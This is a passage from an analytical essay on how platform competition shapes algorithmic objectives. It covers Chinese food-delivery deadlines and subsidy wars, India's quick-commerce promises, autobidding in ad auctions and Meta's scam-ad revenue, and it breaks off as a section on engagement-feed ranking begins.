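Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has studied couriers since 2017, considers shrinking deadlines the most important cause of their accidents. The police figures show that the accidents were common:

| City and period | Police figures |
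|---|---|
| Shanghai, first half of 2017 | A courier killed or injured about every two days |
| Shenzhen, 2017 | 12 couriers killed or injured per quarter |
| Chengdu, 2018 | 196 accidents, 155 people killed or injured |
| Shanghai, first half of 2019 | 325 accidents, 5 deaths, 324 injuries |

The last row comes from Caixin and includes parcel couriers. Meituan and Ele.me each accounted for around a third of it.

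These figures are weak evidence about deadlines because none gives accidents per order. Deliveries were growing quickly, so accidents would have increased even if each trip had stayed as safe as before. Couriers paid per order also have a reason to hurry even without a deadline. Nor does this evidence isolate the effect of competition. That would require comparing accidents per order between similar cities where Meituan faced strong and weak rivals, or in the same city before and after a rival arrived.

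The investigation spread widely online, and both companies responded almost at once. Meituan promised couriers eight extra minutes, lower penalties and longer deadlines in bad weather. Adding eight minutes to a 38-minute limit would roughly restore the 2017 limit. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer five or ten extra minutes, which many people criticized for making courier safety the customer's responsibility.

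Meituan took only days to promise couriers eight more minutes, which suggests that it could relax the deadline without losing its customers to competitors. It already showed customers and couriers different times, so it could give the courier longer without quoting the customer a longer wait. Couriers still complained afterwards about impossible routes.

### How much of this was rivalry?

Renwu's investigation is mostly about the algorithm and the penalties. It mentions rivalry between the platforms in only a few places, and the accounts conflict. Xiong Chongjun, a traffic officer in Shenzhen, thought the platforms' fierce competition had become a competition over delivery times. He sees the accidents but has no special knowledge of how the companies set deadlines.

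A better example is the photo check that both apps used to make sure couriers were wearing a helmet and uniform. Meituan gave couriers five minutes to stop and take the picture, and Ele.me gave them fifteen. Ele.me then cut its limit to five, which couriers saw as an attempt to match Meituan on every measure. Here the tougher practice did spread from one rival to the other, though customers probably don't choose an app for the speed of its helmet checks.

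A courier in Zhengzhou who had worked for both Meituan and Ele.me found Meituan more ruthless. He thought Ele.me could be gentler because it had fewer orders in the area. Meituan had 64.6% of the national market in the first half of 2019. If fear of losing customers were the main cause of harsh treatment, we might expect the smaller company to be harsher. The courier eventually moved to Meituan because it offered him more work.

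Some of the competition was between Meituan's own delivery stations, and a monopolist could set up the same contest. Restaurants near a busy shopping area could often choose between two stations, and they preferred the one whose couriers arrived sooner. That preference and the threat to close the worst stations pushed managers to hurry their couriers.

Labor costs gave Meituan another reason to want fast couriers. According to Caixin, it spent 41 billion yuan on courier labor in 2019, or 74.8% of its delivery revenue. When a platform pays by the order, faster riding saves it money indirectly, because couriers earn more per hour at the same fee and the platform can lower the fee and still find enough of them. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatch let four couriers do the work of five.

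Deadlines also shortened while the market was becoming more concentrated, with Ele.me buying a third competitor, Baidu Waimai, in 2017. Competition could still have contributed, since two delivery apps may compete hard, and Chile's emissions tests got worse mainly when a town went from one station to two. But a single app would have had the same labor costs and could have used the same penalties. The deadlines therefore pass the attribution test only in part, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

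### JD.com enters

The second fight is much easier to attribute. JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, began recruiting restaurants for a delivery service on February 11, 2025. It charged them no commission for the first year, promised social insurance to its full-time couriers, and in April announced more than 10 billion yuan in subsidies. At the end of April, Alibaba, which owns Ele.me, launched Taobao Shangou, a rapid delivery service inside its shopping app Taobao. In July it pledged 50 billion yuan over a year.

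On July 5, Meituan delivered more than 120 million orders. Taobao Shangou then reported more than 80 million in a single day. The regulator summoned all three companies on July 18 and told them to compete rationally.

*外卖大战打了一年半，三家都说自己在好转* (彻诺, 2026), a column on the news site Sina, uses the companies' accounts to track the subsidy war. The table shows the operating profit of Meituan's core local commerce business, which includes food delivery. The last row comes from 凤凰网's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026), and the two negative margins are calculated from the reported losses and revenue.

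| Quarter | Operating profit, billion yuan | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 13.5 | 21.0% |
| July–September 2025 | −14.1 | about −21% |
| January–March 2026 | −2.0 | about −3% |
| April–June 2026 | 5.7 | 7.9% |
| July–September 2026 | 5.7 | 7.3% |

Meituan has recovered only about a third of its old margin, and the recovery paused in the latest quarter. 每日经济新闻's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026), an article generally favorable to Meituan, reports that management blamed the pause on summer bonuses for couriers and the cost of injury insurance, which was extended nationwide in July. Profit per order improved again in September and October.

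JD's founder, Liu Qiangdong, said that the company's food delivery business could lose money forever if the supply chain behind it made money. He also said that 40% of delivery customers went on to buy from JD's shops, which made the losses cheaper than buying advertising from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Alibaba similarly wanted delivery to bring people back to Taobao more often.

For a while, then, the companies accepted losses to win orders. In 2025 they advertised their daily order records. By mid-2026 JD no longer published its number of delivery orders and stressed its shrinking losses, while Alibaba stressed the economics of each order. 彻诺 calls these new scoreboards. This shift is only indirect evidence about the dispatch and coupon algorithms, whose exact targets remain secret, but a company presumably tunes them differently when it wants profitable orders rather than record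 numbers of them.

Much of the gain must have been business stealing, with customers switching apps or ordering delivery instead of eating at the restaurant. National restaurant revenue grew by only 1.1% year on year in July 2025, at the height of the coupons. Discounts make revenue grow more slowly than the number of meals, so people probably did order somewhat more, but demand did not come close to doubling.

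There is little sign that the subsidy war made delivery faster. Meituan reported an average delivery time of 34 minutes for the quarter that included the July peak, while its founder, Wang Xing, had boasted of 28 minutes in 2016. The two figures may cover different kinds of orders, so they don't prove that delivery slowed. But they fit the two-app model, in which rivals who can cut prices compete mostly on price and have less reason to compete on speed.

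### Who paid for the cheap dinners?

Investors paid most of the costs we can count. By 彻诺's calculation, spending rose from the year before by 95.5 billion yuan at Alibaba over five quarters, and by 82.7 billion at Meituan and 57.8 billion at JD over six, for a total of 236 billion yuan (about $35 billion). This total overstates coupon spending because it includes other retail, warehouses and expansion abroad. *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), from China Central Television's news service (央视新闻), gives a lower figure of 156.8 billion yuan for additional marketing in the last three quarters of 2025.

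Customers received much of this money. *外卖大战熄火，你点外卖的习惯是不是被养成了？* (汤 and 冯, 2026) reports that one man in Hangzhou paid less than 5 yuan for a stir-fry in the summer of 2025 and 15.7 yuan for the same dish a year later.

Restaurants also paid for the subsidies, many of them reluctantly. 杨, 郑 and 吕 (2025), in *内卷式竞争没有赢家 外卖补贴大战敲响ESG警钟*, interviewed the owner of a Beijing noodle shop whose customers were getting 17 yuan off, of which the platform paid 10 and the shop paid 7. Before the subsidy war, a typical coupon was worth 5 or 6 yuan and cost the shop 2 or 3. The shop's share had hardly changed, at a little over 40%, but the coupon had roughly tripled. Regular customers had also started ordering through the apps instead of eating in, and some of them ordered a delivery, canceled the courier and ate in the shop.

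Other restaurants did worse. 北京商报's *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026) describes a 42.9 yuan order for which the restaurant covered 27.9 yuan, the platform 14.99 and the customer 0.01. 央视新闻 reports a case, published by Beijing's regulator, in which a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18. People chose these extreme examples because they were shocking, and nobody has published a figure for restaurants' total losses.

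Restaurants could refuse, but another noodle shop owner told 杨 and colleagues that shops outside the promotions got no exposure. The algorithm that decides which restaurants a customer sees thus made the coupons nearly compulsory. A dominant app without rivals could also use its ranking to pressure restaurants, perhaps more effectively, since they would have no other app to switch to. But it would have no reason to make them sell dumplings for almost nothing, because it would earn more commission from higher prices.

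### Did couriers earn more?

Couriers probably benefited while the subsidy war lasted, because a new delivery app, unlike Waymo, competes for labor as well as customers. Food orders across the apps rose from 80 or 90 million a day to a peak above 200 million, and the apps needed people to deliver them. JD alone had more than 150,000 full-time couriers by the end of June 2025.

The direct evidence on pay per order comes from one part-time courier for Taobao Shangou. He told 汤 and 冯 that he used to make 8,000 yuan a month from 1,100 orders and now needs over 200 more orders to earn the same. His pay per order therefore fell by at least 15%, from 7.27 yuan in 2025 to at most 6.15 yuan in August 2026.

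The first figure describes a typical month of 2025 and the second a summer month, so the season may explain part of the difference. The usual pay formula doesn't explain it if it still resembles the one from 2020, when Ele.me paid more per order to couriers who completed more orders. His trips may also have become shorter, his area may have changed, and we don't know how many hours he worked. We can't generalize from one courier in one city to millions, and his figures are far weaker evidence than the trip records in the studies of Uber drivers.

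JD's arrival could have brought couriers a lasting benefit even if their pay fell after the war. When JD entered the market, it set itself apart by offering insurance to full-time couriers. Meituan has since extended injury cover and pension subsidies to couriers across the country, according to 每日经济新闻's *美团2026年三季报* (2026). Competition for couriers may have encouraged this, but the government did too, and it's hard to separate the two effects.

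The evidence about pedestrians and other road users is even thinner, and we don't know how much the subsidies harmed them, if at all. Lin Xianping, an academic quoted in 北京商报, says that the subsidies led platforms to shorten delivery times and made the roads much more dangerous. He gives no data, and Meituan's 34-minute average doesn't support his claim. A surge in orders could cause more accidents even if deadlines stayed the same, because it would put more scooters on the road.

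### The regulator steps in

China's market regulator published ten draft rules on delivery subsidies on June 17, 2026. They would ban sales below cost and long-term, large-scale subsidies that disrupt the market (Xu, 2026, *China proposes ban on 'irrational' food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*). Platforms would have to publish information before and after each subsidy campaign. The draft would also forbid them from using their rankings, algorithms or rules to force restaurants into promotions, and from passing the cost on to restaurants or couriers (央视新闻).

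Public comment on the draft rules closed on July 17. The regulator promised to revise the rules and issue them quickly, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The subsidy war had largely ended before the draft came out. By then the companies had lost enormous sums and the regulator had already summoned them. All three immediately declared their support for the rules.

Industry analyst Liu Dingding expects the rules to protect smaller competitors and shift competition from price to quality (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*). It is doubtful that they will protect smaller competitors. JD broke into a market that two companies controlled by spending heavily at a loss, and the rules may prevent the next entrant from doing the same. Meituan kept more than half of all orders even at the height of the subsidy war, so it has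 good reason to welcome an end to it.

The second part could be a problem for couriers, because speed is one kind of quality, and rivals in the two-app model compete on speed when they can't cut prices. A limit on coupons is much milder than a fixed price, but it also pushes apps to compete on speed. The published summaries of the draft contain no limit on how short a deadline may be.

Other measures do deal with couriers. *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) describes a national standard from December 2025 that aims to improve their labor protections. The standard is only a recommendation, but the big platforms said they would follow it. In August 2026, 每日经济新闻 reported that Meituan, Taobao Shangou and JD would stop the delivery clock at red lights in Beijing. This small change to the objective removes one reward for breaking traffic laws. If all three adopt it, none has to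 fear that a rival will gain by leaving the clock running.

### India's 10-minute promise

In India, Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy's Instamart built their brands on a promise to deliver groceries in about 10 minutes from small warehouses in residential areas. During strikes in December 2025, couriers' unions demanded an end to the promise. In January 2026 the labor ministry pressed the companies to drop it from their advertising. They agreed, and Blinkit replaced its 10-minute slogan with one about the number of products it sells.

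Deepinder Goyal, who then ran Blinkit's parent company, had defended the service a few days earlier. He said that workers packed an order in about two and a half minutes and that the courier then rode just under 2 km in about eight minutes, an average of 15 km/h. He added that couriers couldn't see the delivery time the app had promised the customer.

If that is right, Blinkit is fast mainly because its warehouses are nearby, and a 10-minute delivery need not be more dangerous than a 30-minute one from a restaurant across town. The arithmetic is sound, but a courier who averages 15 km/h can still wait at a gate and then speed through a red light. Couriers paid per order can also feel hurried without a countdown.

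Dropping a slogan doesn't by itself change where warehouses are, how long couriers have to deliver or how they are paid. There was therefore little reason to expect slower deliveries after January, and only a comparison of trip records from before and after could show whether couriers gained any time. The change may help in the longer run by making it harder for the apps to compete publicly by promising ever faster delivery, from 10 minutes to 8 and then to 6. As with the red lights in Beijing, each company loses less if they all retreat together than if it retreats first.

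Companies still face pressure to deliver quickly. Flipkart and Amazon had both entered the market with their own fast services, Flipkart Minutes and Amazon Now. A newcomer can compete safely by opening more warehouses, which shortens couriers' rides. But warehouses are expensive, and each new one takes orders from the others, so companies will also be tempted to get more deliveries out of every courier.

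### Fine the courier or the platform?

Chinese cities have mostly dealt with dangerous riding by punishing the rider. In Shanghai's Pudong district, couriers had to wear an electronic vest with an identification number and could lose their registration after 36 penalty points. They received 12 points for riding without the vest, 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against the traffic. When Renwu's reporters counted couriers on one avenue, more than 70% wore the vest by day, when many officers were on duty, and far fewer did after dark. Some who wore it still broke the law, presumably because a late delivery was worse for them than 3 penalty points.

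A small calculation shows when it matters whom the city fines. Suppose a courier can save *s* minutes on a trip by breaking traffic laws. The platform gains 0.2*s* − 0.01*s*² yuan from the happier customer, and the courier bears risk and strain equivalent to 0.01*s*² yuan. The platform determines *s* by setting the deadline. The courier earns 6 yuan for the order and loses half of that if late. A fine, when there is one, averages 0.08 yuan per minute saved.

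| Minutes saved illegally | No fine | Fine on courier | Fine on platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform must raise the fee to cover the courier's costs | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Platform can leave the fee unchanged | 10 | 10 | 6 |

In the first row, couriers can take other jobs, so the platform has to compensate them for both danger and fines. It ends up paying the fine no matter who gets the ticket, so it sets the same deadline either way.

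In the second row, couriers have no better option. The platform ignores their costs and asks them to save ten minutes by speeding illegally. Meeting the deadline costs a courier 1 yuan in risk and 0.8 yuan in fines, less than the 3 yuan for being late, so the courier keeps speeding and ends up poorer. The fine on couriers would begin to change their behavior only at 0.2 yuan a minute. The same fine on the platform would remove its entire gain from illegal speed.

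Couriers repeatedly told Renwu that someone else would always take the job, which suggests that China in 2020 was closer to the second row. It may have moved towards the first in 2025, when three apps were competing for couriers. Competition for customers makes each saved minute more valuable to a platform, but when platforms also compete for couriers, they can be forced to pay them for the danger.

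Fining the platform is harder in practice. Caixin notes that Meituan and Ele.me hired most of their couriers through outside labor firms, which reduced the platforms' liability. A courier may also be carrying orders for two apps when police stop the scooter. The city would need the platforms' dispatch records to tell which deadline the courier was trying to meet.

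## Ad auctions: automated bidders and platforms competing for advertisers

When someone searches on Google or scrolls through Facebook, an auction decides in a fraction of a second which ads appear. Advertisers compete for the slot, mostly through bidding software, while Google, Meta, TikTok, Amazon and other platforms compete for the advertisers' budgets. Viewers pay nothing and are not the customers in either contest, so a viewer who loses money to a fraudulent ad is a third party.

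Competition between advertisers can waste much of the value of ad slots, and competition between platforms can change how the winning bidder pays. The scam ads on Facebook and Instagram are harder to attribute to either kind of competition.

### How an auction picks and charges a winner

A platform paid only for clicks ranks ads by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance of a click, and usually adjusts the result for the quality of the ad. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click with a 1% chance of a click, and a bookshop bids $1 with a 3% chance. The bookshop wins despite its lower bid, because it scores 3 cents per viewer against the shoe shop's 2. If the platform halved the bookshop's score because its ad was misleading, the shoe shop would win.

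In a *first-price auction*, the bookshop pays its own bid of $1 per click. In a *second-price auction*, it pays the lowest bid that would still have won, about 67 cents. Its bid then determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a bookshop that wants profit can safely bid what a click is worth to it. Economists call such an auction *truthful*. In a first-price auction, the bookshop would do better to bid less than a click is worth. Google nevertheless switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024).

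### Software that buys sales at an average price

Most advertisers no longer choose every bid themselves. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024) reports that over 80% of Google's advertisers, who accounted for 60% of the spending, used automated bidding in 2023. An advertiser gives the software a goal, such as "as many sales as possible at an average cost of at most $10". This goal is the deployed system's objective, and the advertiser is the deployer, even if the platform supplies the software.

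The limit applies to the average, so after a sale that costs little in ads, the software can overpay for the next one. If the first sale costs $4 in ads, the software can spend $16 on the second and still meet the target. A shop that makes $12 on each sale before paying for ads loses $4 on the second one. Advertisers may accept this because maximizing profit would require them to put a dollar value on each sale, which can be difficult, according to the survey.

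Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, worked out the best way to bid for such a goal. If *v* is the number of sales that the software expects from a click and *T* is the target cost per sale, the best bid per click is

bid = (T + 1/α) × v,

where α is the number of extra sales that one more dollar of permitted spending would bring. In the shop's case, a sale that costs $16 uses the $10 that the target allows for it and $6 saved on cheaper sales. So α is 1/6, the number in brackets is 16, and a click with a 5% chance of a sale deserves a bid of 80 cents.

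The number in brackets is the same for every slot, so the software only has to scale all its predictions by one multiplier. With different multipliers, it might pay $16 for a sale on one site while turning down a $14 sale on another, when it could save money by buying the cheaper one instead. In practice, the software finds the multiplier by raising it when the average cost is below the target and lowering it when the cost is above. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful.

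A platform that supplies bidding software has its own interest in how that software bids. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed partly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, treats the platform's total revenue as a goal of the software alongside advertisers' sales. The two goals agree up to a point, since more sales usually mean more spending on ads. But the shop would earn $8 after advertising costs if it paid $4 for one sale, and only $4 if it paid an average of $10 each for two. The platform would earn $4 in the first case and $20 in the second.

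### When the software outbids a better match

Suppose a travel site and a camera shop both use automated bidding software. Each wants as much sales value as it can get without spending more than that value in total. Someone searching for a camera will see slot 1, and someone searching for a flight will see slot 2. The numbers are simplified from an example by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta.

| | Slot 1 (camera search) | Slot 2 (flight search) |
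|---|---|---|
| Worth to the travel site | $12 | $90 |
| Worth to the camera shop | $100 | $0 |
| Travel site's bid, with a multiplier of 10 | $120 | $900 |
| Camera shop's bid, with a multiplier of 1 | $100 | $0 |
| Price the travel site pays as winner | $100 | $0 |

The travel site wins both slots and pays $100 for $102 of value, which meets its target. The camera shop can't respond, because slot 1 would now cost it $120. Neither advertiser gains by changing its own bids, so this is an equilibrium. The slots produce $102 of value when they could have produced $190.

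The $12 that the travel site gains from slot 1 is business stealing, and the camera shop loses far more than that. A company that owned both businesses would give slot 1 to the camera shop, so the loss passes the attribution test. But the loss also depends on the narrow target. A travel site that wanted profit would buy only slot 2 and make $90, instead of buying both slots and making $2.

Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that the damage is limited. When all advertisers in a truthful auction use this kind of software, they together get at least half the value of the best possible allocation. This holds for any number of advertisers, even if they have budgets or several cost targets.

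The reason is easiest to see when each advertiser must get back at least what it spends, so that no multiplier is below 1. If an advertiser wins a slot that the best allocation would give to another, it must pay at least what the slot is worth to that other advertiser. Total payments can't exceed the total value that advertisers receive, so the misplaced slots can't be worth more than that total, and neither can the slots that already have the right winner. The best allocation combines these two groups, so it is worth at most twice what the advertisers get now. In the example, the misplaced slot is worth $100, and the travel site pays $100 and receives $102 in value.

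A first-price auction would fix the problem in this example if each advertiser had to use one multiplier. Both would bid what the slots are worth to them, the camera shop would win slot 1 for $100, and the travel site would win slot 2 for $90. But software that can tailor each bid could offer $101 for slot 1 and one cent for slot 2, and take both again. The survey reports that first-price auctions lose no value when each bidder must use a single multiplier, but can lose up to half without that restriction. More optimization pressure, here a freer search for good bids, makes the worst case much worse.

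Recent work has mostly confirmed the factor of two. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, find the same bound under two common auction formats when a retailer can win several slots at once for different products. A market can have several equilibria, some better than others. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that finding the good ones is computationally hard. The software may also never reach an equilibrium. According to the survey, three simple bidding programs can keep reacting to one another in an endless cycle.

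Losing half the value is a worst case. These proofs don't show how much value real auctions lose, and they count only value to advertisers. According to the survey, a standard truthful auction can perform arbitrarily badly if ads harm the people who see them. Minimum prices that vary by auction or by advertiser can restore a guarantee.

### How a rival platform changes the auction

A platform with no competitors would prefer first-price auctions if its advertisers used a single multiplier, since it would collect $190 instead of $100 in the example. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a second platform can reverse this preference. In the paper's model, each platform chooses a payment rule, and advertisers then decide how to bid on each platform.

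An advertiser gets the most from its money when one more sale costs the same on every platform. A higher bid wins extra slots, but on a first-price platform it also raises the price of the slots the advertiser already wins, which doesn't happen on a second-price platform. So when a first-price platform competes with a second-price one, advertisers bid less on the first-price platform and more on the other.

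In the main numerical example, slots lie along a line from 0 to 1. A slot at position *q* is worth *q* to one advertiser and 1 − *q* to the other, and neither may spend more than the value it gets back. The table shows one platform's revenue.

| This platform's rule | Rival uses first-price | Rival uses second-price |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Second-price | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Each platform earns more with a second-price auction, whatever its rival uses, so both choose it. When only one has switched from first-price to second-price, advertisers bid about 3.43 times their values there and 0.86 times their values on the first-price platform, so their bids are about four times as high on the second-price platform. That platform collects only the losing bids, which add up to a third of the winning ones, but because bids are four times as high, it still earns more by switching.

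The same test works more generally in the model. Aggarwal and colleagues call the ratio of the bids "elasticity" and the ratio of losing to winning values "competition". If the product of the two is above 1, every platform should choose a second-price auction. If slots go to the right advertisers under either rule, the answer doesn't depend on the number or size of the platforms, as long as there are at least two.

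In the example, the platforms' combined revenue is 1.5 whichever rules they use, so a single owner would have no reason to prefer one. If second-price auctions sent some slots to the wrong advertiser, the owner would prefer first-price. Two competing platforms may still both choose second-price if this waste is small, and both then earn less than if they had stayed with first-price. Their choice passes the attribution test, though the harm falls on advertisers and the platforms themselves. If the waste is large, both platforms return to first-price.

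A platform could easily choose the wrong auction rule based on a short experiment. If it tries first-price auctions for a few weeks, the bidding software adjusts at once and revenue may rise. Advertisers notice more slowly that they are getting less for their money, and only later lower their targets on that platform and spend more elsewhere. A short test would therefore make first-price auctions look better, even though they lose the platform money in the long run.

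The 2026 version of *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Schvartzman, Perlroth and Zhao) extends the comparison to a general rule for choosing between auction formats. This is still a theory by Google researchers about how platforms should choose, and it includes no data on their actual choices. The model also leaves out some reasons for real platforms to use first-price auctions. For instance, an advertiser that pays its own bid doesn't have to trust the platform's account of what others bid.

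### Higher prices for shoppers

Advertising can raise prices even for people who never see the ads. Bergemann and colleagues quote a 2020 report by Britain's competition authority, which expected platforms with market power to charge more for ads and sellers to pass the cost on to consumers. In their own model, a platform without rivals knows what each shopper would pay. Sellers also have their own shops, where a low price limits what they can charge people on the platform. They therefore raise their shop prices, and people who don't use the platform pay more.

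Prices rise more when the platform runs whole campaigns for a fixed fee than when sellers bid in an auction. The auction discourages a seller from raising its own shop's price, because the increase would let rivals charge platform shoppers more and so bid more against it. A platform without rivals causes this harm, so the harm fails the attribution test.

Rivalry between sellers can also raise prices. *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms* (Saremi and Subramanian, 2026) finds that automated bidding can lead sellers to charge more for their products to limit competition for ads. Both results come from models, and neither measures how much prices have risen in practice.

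### Meta's scam ads

On November 6, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a cache of internal Meta documents. The article appears in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. This figure covers more than fraud, since it includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

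Meta automatically bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is a fraud, so one rated at 90% can keep advertising. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access.

Suspected scammers below the threshold have to pay more to win an auction, which Meta calls a "penalty bid". Suppose that the best honest bid is $3 and that Meta halves the suspect's bid when it ranks the ads. A suspect who bids $5 now loses. One who bids $8 still wins but must pay $6 instead of $3, because only a bid above $6 beats $3 after halving. Meta sells fewer scam ads this way but earns more from each. (The size of the real penalty isn't public.)

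Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests of the penalty showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue overall. That suggests the policy reduced fraud and was not simply a way to make money from it. Charging more is also reasonable when a company can't tell whether an advertiser is honest. But showing a real scammer's ad does harm at any price, because the scammer's income is the victims' loss, and the penalty goes to Meta instead of the victims.

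According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. That limit was about $135 million for the first half of the year, and it also counted revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from higher-risk scam ads, about 26 times the limit. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

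These revenue figures don't measure how much Meta would lose by removing the ads, because another advertiser would take the slot. Suppose a scammer bids $8 in a second-price auction and two honest advertisers bid $6 and $5. The scammer wins and pays $6. If Meta bans the scammer, the $6 bidder wins and pays $5, so Meta loses only $1. Scammers can also raise the prices that honest advertisers pay. If an honest advertiser bids $8 and the scammer bids $6, the honest advertiser wins and pays $6, but would pay $5 if the scammer were banned. The ban would again cost Meta $1, even though the scam ad never appears and earns nothing.

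This may help explain how Meta could plan to reduce scams substantially while allowing only a small loss of revenue. It aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no updated figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had given up on reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

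A second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025, gives a better idea of how much Meta could reduce banned ads when it tried. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion advertising on Meta's platforms in 2024, and about 19% of that paid for ads for scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and again accepted new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

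### Did rivals make Meta more lenient?

Rivalry would explain Meta's leniency only if the company feared that stricter rules would send advertisers to its competitors. The managers quoted by Reuters worry about losing revenue, not about advertisers moving to Google or TikTok. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish Chinese partners whose accounts were full of banned ads, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high", an answer that a platform with no rivals could also have given.

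Meta seems to have become stricter about some impersonation scams because it feared upsetting advertisers. In 2022, it told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities or major brands. According to a document from that year, these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce engagement and revenue. Competition for advertisers may therefore protect the brands that scammers impersonate but do little for the people they defraud.

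Meta's competitors also appear to have been stricter. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its business in China, found TikTok "stricter" and reported that Google required thorough identity checks. If competition for advertisers were the main cause of leniency, Google and TikTok should have been lenient too, since they compete with Meta for many of the same budgets. The evidence is limited because the April review gives no reasons for its conclusion and Propellerfish relied partly on accounts from people in the trade.

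Rivalry could also have acted less directly, by reducing slack. Meta planned to spend up to $72 billion in 2025, much of it in the race to build AI, and Zuckerberg assured investors that the advertising business could pay for it. Two years earlier, the company had put so much into AI and virtual reality that it ordered safety staff to restrict their use of its computers. However, Reuters' account does not link the 0.15% limit to the AI race, and a company that can afford to invest $72 billion has plenty of slack.

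Meta's market power may have allowed it to be lenient about fraud. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and advertisers stay because the people do, so Meta can tolerate a lot of fraud before either group leaves. But market power didn't make leniency inevitable, since Google dominates search at least as thoroughly and was apparently stricter.

Regulation explains more of the variation that Reuters documents. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate enforcement on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. According to a document from the following month, leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than it earned from the ads.

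On this evidence, most of Meta's conduct can't be attributed to competition, because a platform without rivals would have had the same revenue to protect and even less reason to worry about unhappy advertisers. As with Uber and Meituan, comparing places where rivals are strong with places where they are weak would be more conclusive.

### Fines and lawsuits

The possible fines have since grown. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. The ads appeared billions of times in the EU, and some used AI-generated public figures to promote fake investments, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission*. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam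 Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

In a final decision, the Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Meta's projection implies revenue of about $160 billion in 2024, so the maximum would be over $9 billion. That is more than a year's income from higher-risk scam ads and about nine times the penalties Meta expected. The Commission may impose a much smaller fine, or none.

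In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 230, a law that largely protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Meta has invoked it against a suit by the Consumer Federation of America, which argues that the law doesn't grant such broad immunity (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

Other plaintiffs allege that Meta did more than publish the ads. Three users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued in September 2026, claiming that Meta helped create, place and target the ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Rhode Island made a similar claim in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A test by Horwitz gives the argument some support. When he placed ads promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI, and the ads reached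 more than 20,000 people.

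## Engagement feeds: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok

Facebook and TikTok show ads between posts and videos that a separate algorithm picks for each user. The apps are free and rely on advertising revenue, so they compete for people's time. In this competition, unlike the one for advertisers' budgets, the users are the customers. They can leave a feed that makes them miserable and open another, but competition may still not protect them, because feeds learn mostly from what people do, and people don't always watch what they would choose on reflection.

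### How a feed orders posts

For every post it could show next, a feed predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each prediction *p* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest score first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Machine learning supplies the predictions, but people at the company choose the weights, which are the core of the deployed objective. Suppose a feed has three posts to show and makes these predictions about one user:

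| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a long comment | Minutes of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's wedding photo | 40% | 3% | 0.1 |
| Stranger's cooking video | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Neighbor's political rant | 8% | 6% | 0.3 |

The next table scores the posts with three sets of weights.

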